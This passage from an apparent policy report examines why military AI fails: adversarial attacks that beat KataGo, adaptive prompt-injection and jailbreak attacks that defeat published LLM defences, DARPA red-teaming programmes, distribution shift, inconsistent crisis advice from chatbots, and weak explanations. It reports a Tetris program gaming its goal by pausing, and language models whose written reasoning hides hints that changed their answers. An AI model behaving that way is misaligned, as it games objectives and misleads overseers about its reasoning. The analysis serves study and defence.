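The better case for fusion is that it raises the enemy's costs. A plywood dummy that fools a camera also needs a heater to fool a thermal sensor and metal to fool a radar, which makes it heavier and more expensive. Fusion can also warn the operator, because if a spoof fools only two of the sensors, the third will disagree. But at these error rates the three sensors disagree on about 14 per cent of objects even without spoofing, so an operator will soon stop investigating disagreements. A disagreement is more informative when the same sensor keeps disagreeing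 with the others about the same object.

### Does greater skill bring robustness?

More capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes, and the board game Go offers an unusually clean test of whether they are also harder to fool. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Computers now play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, learned mostly by playing against itself, so it has faced an opponent in every game of its training.

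In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Its first successful version got KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. The researchers then wrote a rule that prevented this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

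They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. With 4,096 steps of search before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it still lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

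The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions that ordinary games between strong players apparently never produced. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An attack that took a great deal of computing to find can therefore be simple enough for a person to carry out from memory.

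KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when that version searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 search steps. The retrained attacker still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

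Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to repair KataGo. They tested later versions that had trained on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained to close it. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the original type of network was at fault. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the finished defence.

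| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| More ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
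| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks were again rings, with different shapes inside or around them. A human player would find every variant about equally easy to handle. KataGo trained on thousands of examples and still did not learn the general idea, which an expert can explain to a beginner. One attacker found a new manoeuvre, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 steps.

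The defences helped. Successful attacks took more computing, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once KataGo searched further ahead. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could put an attack beyond anyone's computing budget. But the new attackers needed only a fraction of the computing that had gone into the defended programs, 26 per cent for the last attacker of the contest and under 5 per cent for the separately trained one.

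Go ought to favour the defender, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and, as Tseng and colleagues note, a Go program need not sacrifice ordinary skill to become robust, as an image model may have to. Their failure to make one robust is therefore good evidence against the hope that models will become robust simply by getting better. It is weaker evidence about how easily an enemy could attack a fielded system, because the attackers in these studies could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy. An enemy would need something comparable, such as a working model recovered from a crashed drone, or an openly available model that the force had adopted.

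### Defences for language models

The gap between old attacks and new ones is just as wide for chatbots. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero against most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

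Two defences that use extra wording to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but over 95 per cent of attacks adapted to defeat them. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 per cent against a model with further training to resist prompt injection. Filters that screen text for hidden instructions did little better, although attacks on the most resistant one succeeded only 71 per cent of the time. Another defence depends on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. It failed 76 per cent of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent of the time against those who did, so secrecy helped only a little.

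People are still better than software at beating these defences. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the contestants between them beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of the cases.

An enemy who plants a document for a military chatbot to read would have a harder time than the attackers in this study. They had ample computing power and, when testing the filters, could see the confidence score each attempt received, while the enemy may never learn whether the chatbot even opened the document. The study also predates the newest models, which did better against prompt injection in the results described earlier in this report. It is mainly useful as a guide to interpreting such results, since a low success rate on a fixed collection of attacks shows only how a model handles that collection. NIST, the American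 standards agency, likewise argues that security tests must keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular defences.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A filter is worth having on a staff network, where much of the hostile text may come from people who never studied the system, as long as nobody relies on it to stop attackers who have studied it.

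### DARPA's attempts

DARPA recognised the problem early, when it announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to develop defences against broad categories of attack, along with a theory of why models are vulnerable.

The clearest public results of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for testing. The programme's summary page, *GARD*, lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for studying printed patches, and training material for researchers on common approaches to building defences. Armory lets a researcher run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again. This makes weak defences easier to expose, but a defence that passes may still fail against an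 attack designed specifically for it.

GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said then that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He gave no figures for how well the defences worked, and "state of the art" ranks them against other defences, which were poor.

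A year later DARPA launched a more modest successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to find out how vulnerable military systems are in the field. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because researchers have tested attacks mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings. That starting point suggests GARD did not produce a defence the Pentagon could rely on.

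SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team may combine physical disguises, calculated attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, sensors or data links.

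The plan gives the red team nine months against a self-driving ground vehicle, which it tries to slow down, and then nine months against a drone, whose missions it tries to spoil. Each exercise has four experiments. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the red team's effectiveness as:

1/(*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour. Then *P* is 0.5 and effectiveness is 2. The goal is for effectiveness in the fourth experiment to be 40 per cent higher than in the first, which would be 2.8 in this example.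 The team could reach 2.8 by slowing the vehicle to about 1.4 kilometres an hour, or by making the same attack quicker and cheaper to prepare.

It makes sense to include time and cost, because an attack that takes a laboratory six months may not matter in a war. But the core measure is progress in attacking, and a force could learn a great deal about its weaknesses this way without repairing any.

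SABER also leaves out language models, the systems with the most users. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the exercises exclude them and concentrate on models that classify sensor data. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results of the exercises appear to be public.

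### Is fast repair enough?

Some people think invulnerability is the wrong goal. In electronic warfare, armed forces use radios and radars even though none is safe from every kind of interference. They watch for new kinds of jamming, change frequencies or software, and expect the enemy to respond. The RAND team's comparison with wartime radar supports this view.

The Go experiments give this view some support. Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A defender who sees each new attack promptly may therefore be able to keep up with less computing than the attacker uses.

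How well this works depends on timing. Suppose an enemy needs *A* days to develop a new attack after the last one stops working, the defender needs *D* days to notice it, and engineers then need *F* days to repair the model. The share of time during which the system is open to attack is:

(*D* + *F*)/(*A* + *D* + *F*)

If *A* is 60, *D* is 30 and *F* is 10, the system is exposed 40 per cent of the time. Halving the repair time lowers this only to 37 per cent, while halving the time to notice lowers it to 29 per cent. Armed forces can shorten repairs by keeping engineers, data and computers ready. The time to notice is harder to shorten, because a successful spoof gives no warning. A force that wants to rely on repair should probably spend more on checking its systems' answers against what is on the ground than on retraining them faster.

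The calculation also assumes that the enemy develops attacks one at a time. If he has several ready, *A* shrinks towards zero and the system is exposed almost continuously, no matter how quickly it is repaired. KataGo's history suggests this could happen, since variants of the same attack kept working after the original had stopped working.

An adversary can also hold an attack back until the opening hours of a war. Engineers would then have no earlier incident to learn from, and the campaign could end before they noticed and repaired the fault. If that took 40 days, the repair would have come too late for the 38 days of US strikes on Iran mentioned earlier.

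## Why are the failures of an immature system hard to foresee?

A system can also fail in the opening hours of a war without enemy interference, because it may never have encountered those conditions. Its makers usually know that it will make some mistakes, but they find it much harder to predict which ones, since a learned model has no written rules to inspect and a test score measures performance only on inputs like those in the test.

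### A new sensor and a new angle

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when its sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

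The 90 per cent figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, and Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor. The 25 per cent was a rough figure from a test, although Military Times places it "in real conditions". The two figures are easily misremembered as a model's accuracy in the laboratory and in the field. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

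The case is still a clear example of distribution shift. Nothing in training controls what a model does with a view it has never had. An overall score can hide the problem:

accuracy = sum of (share of pictures of each type × accuracy on that type)

Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of oblique views right but only 25 per cent of views from above. It would score 93.6 per cent on a test in which 2 per cent of the pictures were taken from above, but 39 per cent in a war in which 80 per cent were.

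Mary "Missy" Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls AI brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that brittleness comes from training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily film more Russian or Chinese missiles. Engineers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but only for conditions the engineers have thought of.

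Project Maven has had the same trouble with weather. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The same data put Maven's accuracy below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Some of that drop may not be due to training, because fog hides vehicles from people too. Separating the effects of training and visibility would require the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions.

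### Learning the wrong clue

Sometimes a model performs well because it has learned something other than what its makers intended. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the model came to rely heavily on the ink. It would score well on test pictures with the same marks, but in a clinic it would be used to help make the diagnosis, before a doctor had marked the lesion.

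Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) argues, as D'Amour and colleagues summarise it, that many models may do well on test data from the same source as the training data, but only some of them solve the problem as their makers intended.

The training rule given earlier shows why an easy clue can keep a model from learning a better one. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the weight is multiplied by that input again when the score is computed, so the step's effect on the score grows with the square of the input. Suppose a road appears in the truck pictures as an input of 1 and the shape of the wheels as an input of 0.1. If both weights start at zero, then after one step the road adds 100 times as much to the score as the wheels do. Once the road alone gives nearly the right answer, the error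 is close to zero, and further training barely changes the weight on the wheels.

More pictures of the same kind don't remove the shortcut. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that a network that relies on surroundings may label the same object differently in different places, and that this problem persists when the collected data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. A careful person could notice that all the trucks in the pictures are on roads, but nobody could notice the faint patterns described earlier.

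### Equal in the test, different in use

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained on the same pictures may have different faults, because the training data often do not determine which of many equally good models the engineers will get. They call this underspecification.

A simple model for recognizing trucks might have just two inputs, "road" and "outline", each +1 when present and −1 when absent. In training, every picture has either both or neither. The score is *a* × road + *b* × outline. Since the two inputs are always equal in training, each step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so any difference between their random starting values remains.

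| | Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Final weights | Confidence in "truck", on a road | Confidence in "truck", off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 98% | 12% |
| Model B | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 98% | 88% |

No test on trucks that stay on roads can distinguish these models, but model A misses a truck as soon as it drives into a field.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which controls the random parts of training. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, severely degraded ones, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

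| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. Picking the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because that score was a poor guide to how a copy handled degraded pictures. Even where the average scores stayed close, the copies made different mistakes. Two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

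All 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, and the average fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between them. Distribution shift therefore caused most of the fall, and underspecification accounts only for those smaller differences, which were due to chance.

A medical experiment in the same study is closer to the Air Force case because it also involved a new sensor. The researchers made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and compared how well two of them matched confidence to accuracy. The results were almost identical on the four types of camera used in training but differed markedly on a fifth. So retraining a military detector to recognise a new disguise may also change how it behaves in snow or smoke, even if its usual test score stays the same.

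### Faults that combine

A model in service is one part of a larger system, and parts that work well on their own can fail when combined. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are normal in systems where many parts affect one another and faults spread before anyone can intervene. In such systems, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way no designer considered. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) apply this argument to military AI in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. They note that the study of such accidents began with cases like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and they think neural networks carry similar risks because people can't see how the networks process information.

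Engineers cannot test every combination of states in a system with many parts. If a system has 20 parts and each can be in four states, engineers can check every part in every state with 80 tests, but the whole system has 4²⁰ combined states, or about 1.1 trillion.

An accident off California on 23 June 2025 followed this pattern. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing self-driving boats to a US Navy test, with the boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one boat a message that disabled the safety lock on its autonomy mode. The software was programmed to keep the boat at least 80 metres from all other objects. The boat sped off while still tied to the towboat, and its swerving capsized the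 towboat and threw the captain into the water. The self-driving boat then turned back towards the towboat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in the way, and a third crew rescued the man, who was not seriously injured.

The 80-metre rule made sense on the open sea, but a boat under tow could not comply with it. No enemy was involved, and nothing in the account attributes the failure to a learned model. L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator was not its employee. Afterwards the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

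Learned systems can apply a badly chosen goal just as literally. C4ISRNET, summarising a 2018 primer by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, describes a Tetris-playing program that paused the game just before it would have lost. The primer's military example is a network defence system that learns that people bring in malware and locks them out.

Interactions are even harder to foresee when the other system belongs to an enemy, because neither side can run its software against the other's before a war. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) calls interactions between deployed military systems "impossible to model", particularly those between opposing nations. That may be too strong, since armies do simulate their opponents.

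### Invented facts and changing advice

Language models' failures are also hard to anticipate because the models fabricate information and give different answers to the same question at different times.

These models fabricate because they predict likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. When an officer asks who commands an obscure battalion, the model predicts a rank and a surname because it has learned that pattern from thousands of similar sentences. Even if the right name never appeared in its training text, the model still gives every possible surname a probability, and the software picks one. Developers train models to answer that they don't know, but this tendency is also learned and can fail, and an invented surname looks the same as one learned from the training text.

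Inconsistency comes partly from the way the software picks words. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score for word *i*, the probability of choosing that word is:

*P*(*i*) = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (sum of e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*) over all words *j*)

*T*, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the software chooses them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it chooses the first word more than 99 per cent of the time, and at zero it always does. Each chosen word affects all the later ones, so an early difference can lead to different advice.

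Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because rewording the question changes the scores. If "withdraw" has a score of 2.0 and "reinforce" has 1.9, a new phrasing that lowers "withdraw" to 1.8 reverses the recommendation.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to advise the American president in its own words. They ran 20 simulations per model, collected 20 replies in each, and scored every pair of replies for inconsistency, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores in between, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the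 meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that the content differed.

All five models gave replies that varied more than a mere change of wording would produce, and the OpenAI models did so even at a temperature of 0.2. When the researchers set the temperature to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning, the replies still differed in content, and for most models they differed about as much as they had at 0.2. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference.

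A high inconsistency score doesn't always mean opposite advice. In one pair of GPT-4 replies that scored 0.73, both began with diplomacy through the United Nations. One then advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. Two human advisers could reasonably give a president these same proposals. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested only one type of crisis, and the models they used are now old.

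In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, had models choose from a list of options, which avoided the problem of comparing texts. For crises, the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight newer models answered every question five times, with the options in random order and a temperature of 1.

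A model's five answers to a crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. The order of the options explains little of this variation, since models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time.

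Unanimity is a strict measure, because a model that gave its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time would be unanimous on only 43 per cent of questions (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). If the models had been that consistent on every question, at least four of the five answers would have agreed about 83 per cent of the time, but the actual share was 67 per cent. The inconsistency is therefore concentrated in some questions, on which a model has no settled answer.

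As a simple precaution, staff can ask an important question several times in different words and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistency can help expose fabrication. Agreement is less informative, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

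Neither study compared the models with people, who also change their minds. Multiple-choice questions also leave out options such as asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. Still, similar results have appeared across several generations of models. A 2024 wargame study by Rivera and colleagues, cited in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), found no predictable pattern in five models' decisions to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results for 12 more recent models.

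### Plans and boats on trial

Recent military trials have produced failures of both software and machinery. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that in an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The staff therefore took about 320 seconds per plan and the AI about 0.8, which accounts for the claim in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI was about 400 times faster.

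Not all the plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of a plan that relied on infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Claude did not say how many plans were faulty. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, and the staff could have written nine of their own in that time.

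The best-known failure at sea occurred in May 2025, when the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, software from the company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming hazards to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) broke the story, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* excerpts the article. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

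Idling is often a safe response to a confusing command, but it's less safe among moving boats. Two months later, in another Navy test, a drone boat stalled, and another from a different manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck, as Reuters reported from videos.

Anduril replied that it does fail often, and does so deliberately. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's argument that the reported incidents are a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. In one test, engineers found a software fault in the Altius drone's launch tube, paused the demonstration and flew the drone successfully two days later.

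The company is right that trials exist to find faults, and a programme whose trials never fail is probably testing under easy conditions. The Altius example supports this. The boats fit the argument less well, because the sailors complained about safety violations and misleading guidance from the company as well as the fault. A trial makes a system safer only if people report what went wrong and the maker acts on it. The number of tests is also of little use unless we know what conditions they covered. No public evidence shows that a learned model caused the boats to stop, so the case is evidence about immature software in general.

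### Failures nobody looked for

Most of these failures were foreseeable in kind, if not in detail. Anyone who knew that the Air Force program had trained on oblique views could have expected trouble with views from above, and Simpson introduced the result with an ironic "What a surprise". Planners routinely consider the weather before an air strike. A safety engineer could have asked, before the self-driving boat was towed, what would happen if its autonomy mode came on, even if nobody could have predicted that it would turn back towards the man in the water. According to The Daily Upside, Ukrainian troops complained that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming, and jamming was to be expected in Ukraine.

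Chance failures are different, because engineers can foresee how often they will happen but not when. Engineers can't predict which of 50 identically trained classifiers will perform worst on pixelated pictures, or what a chatbot will advise the fifth time it is asked the same question. But they can measure how much the results vary by training several copies or asking the chatbot several times.

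Even a diligent search might miss some failures. The clearest example is KataGo's weakness at Go, which ordinary play had not revealed. Some combinations among a trillion possible states are probably just as hard to find. A force can prepare for such failures by limiting the damage any failure can do, for example with a physical switch that works whatever the software is doing.

The distinction affects who is responsible. A commander can accept the risk of a fault that nobody could have found, but unpredictability is a poor excuse if a model fails in the rain and no one tested it in those conditions.

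### What maturity can cure

If brittleness comes from narrow assumptions, as Cummings argues, a system should mature as its makers test and train it under a wider range of conditions. Anduril's many trials rest on the same reasoning, and it holds for much of what goes wrong. More viewpoints in the training data should reduce failures like the one Simpson described, and pictures from varied surroundings make a shortcut less useful. The changes made after the towboat accident should prevent a repeat.

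But a system can mature only if it is exposed to the right conditions. Peacetime exercises can supply snow, night and smoke, but they can't supply enough pictures of an enemy's newest launcher or show how civilians will move through a besieged city. Maven reportedly still struggled in bad weather years after the project began in 2017, so time in service had not been enough to fix the problem.

Scale alone doesn't remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier trained on far more pictures. It was more accurate than the smaller one on every test, scoring 55.5 per cent on pixelated pictures compared with 19.7 per cent. But its copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pictures with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. They recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters in use, and they found signs that requiring such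 behaviour need not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests.

Accidents caused by interactions between components may even become more likely as a programme grows. Each new sensor, data feed or AI agent may have a good record on its own, but it adds combinations that nobody has tried, so experience with the old arrangement only partly applies.

Updates cause a similar loss. Testing and using a model shows how one set of weights behaves, and retraining replaces those weights. The companies behind the chatbots on GenAI.mil release new models every few months. An officer who has spent half a year learning where a chatbot goes wrong may have to relearn it after an update, even if the interface looks the same.

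## Why is a failure hard to explain afterwards?

After a harmful error, a commander has to decide whether to keep using the system, and that depends on what went wrong. Investigators can often establish what input a learned model received and what output it produced, but they find it much harder to determine why it produced that output or whether an enemy caused it.

### Predicting a system and understanding it

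*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines two qualities that people want from military AI. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Understandability is how well they can explain why it acted as it did.

A system can be predictable without being explainable, and vice versa. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) points out that a trained assault dog is predictable to its handler although nobody can see its reasoning. Wood also quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is reliable, its operators can't predict exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find inside. But if engineers wrote its rules by hand, they could use its log to explain every turn afterwards.

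Wood replies that nobody can say exactly what a soldier will do in a tunnel either. He thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what the drone will do when it meets a particular thing. The tunnel operators know the rule the drone follows but not what it will meet. After a learned model fails, investigators may have both the model's rule and what it met saved on a disk, and still be unable to say why the rule led to what the model did.

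### What investigators can recover

In the earlier example, an army strikes a bus because a detector labelled it a missile launcher. To reconstruct the error, investigators need the frames the detector received, the exact version of its weights and software, its settings, and a log of its outputs and the operators' actions. They can then run the detector again on the same frames. If it now labels the bus correctly, they should look for something that differed on the day, such as a corrupted file or another version of the software.

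Investigators may not have all the evidence they need to explain a failure. A drone that explodes at its target destroys its computer, and headquarters may have only compressed video, in which the faint patterns that fool a model can be lost. For a chatbot, investigators need the whole conversation, every document it read and the random choices made in generating its replies, but the company may have since replaced the model.

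Even a complete record doesn't contain reasons. A person reading 7 billion weights at one per second would need about 222 years, and would learn little, because a weight has an effect only in combination with others. Take one unit in a network that calculates:

*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

A unit in a neural network might output 1 when a picture shows both a long roof and a tube, and 0 if either is missing. Removing either feature eliminates the the whole output, so each accounts for 100 per cent of it. Investigators can divide the credit between them only by adopting a convention. A real network has a great many such units, and most respond to mixtures of features that have no name.

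Investigators learn more by changing the picture and running the model again. If the label changes when they erase the road, the model was probably relying on the road. This test might expose the kind of shortcut described earlier. But a picture with a blank strip in place of the road is unlike anything in the training data, so the strip itself may have caused the change.

In another approach, described in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), engineers train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the complex one, and then examine the simple model instead. Some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". If the two models agree on 95 per cent of pictures, the picture of the bus may be among the other 5 per cent, where the simple model can't explain the complex one's answer.

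### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. The simplest kind shows ∂*S*/∂*x* for each pixel, where *S* is the score for the label and *x* is the pixel's value. This is nearly the same gradient that an attacker calculates.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the map as they went. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. The simple maps and those from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same even when all the weights were random.

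Some methods were harder to judge by eye. In one test, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after random weights had replaced those in several blocks of the network. The formula helps to explain this for the method that multiplies each point's brightness by its gradient, *x* × ∂*S*/∂*x*. Where a picture is black, *x* is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore look like the digit even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly like some heat maps.

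These tests are old, but they still show that we can't judge a heat map by whether it looks sensible. Passing them is only weak evidence that a map explains the model's output, because a map can depend on the model and still reveal little about how it produced that output. Wood cites a case in which two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog were remarkably similar, although one was meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

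Explanations may also be least reliable in the cases where investigators most need them. Lindelauf and Meerveld write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that explanations of object detectors often degrade when the data change. They work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre and are probably speaking from experience, but they give no measurements.

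### Reasons written by a language model

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the record an investigator wants. To test whether that record is accurate, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

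Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models and obtained 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these, depending on the model. The share also varied with the hint, but had little to do with the model's size.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
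| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The hints that models were least likely to acknowledge resemble ordinary events on a staff. An officer may tell a chatbot what the general thinks, or return to a question it answered the day before. Either could change the chatbot's advice without appearing in its written reasoning.

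The percentages are uncertain. Across all the models, the rate was 69.7 per cent when one language model judged the texts and 82.6 per cent with a different procedure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study but 39 per cent in a 2025 study that he cites, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent. Young thinks the difference is partly because his hints were more explicit. The questions came from academic tests, not from staff work.

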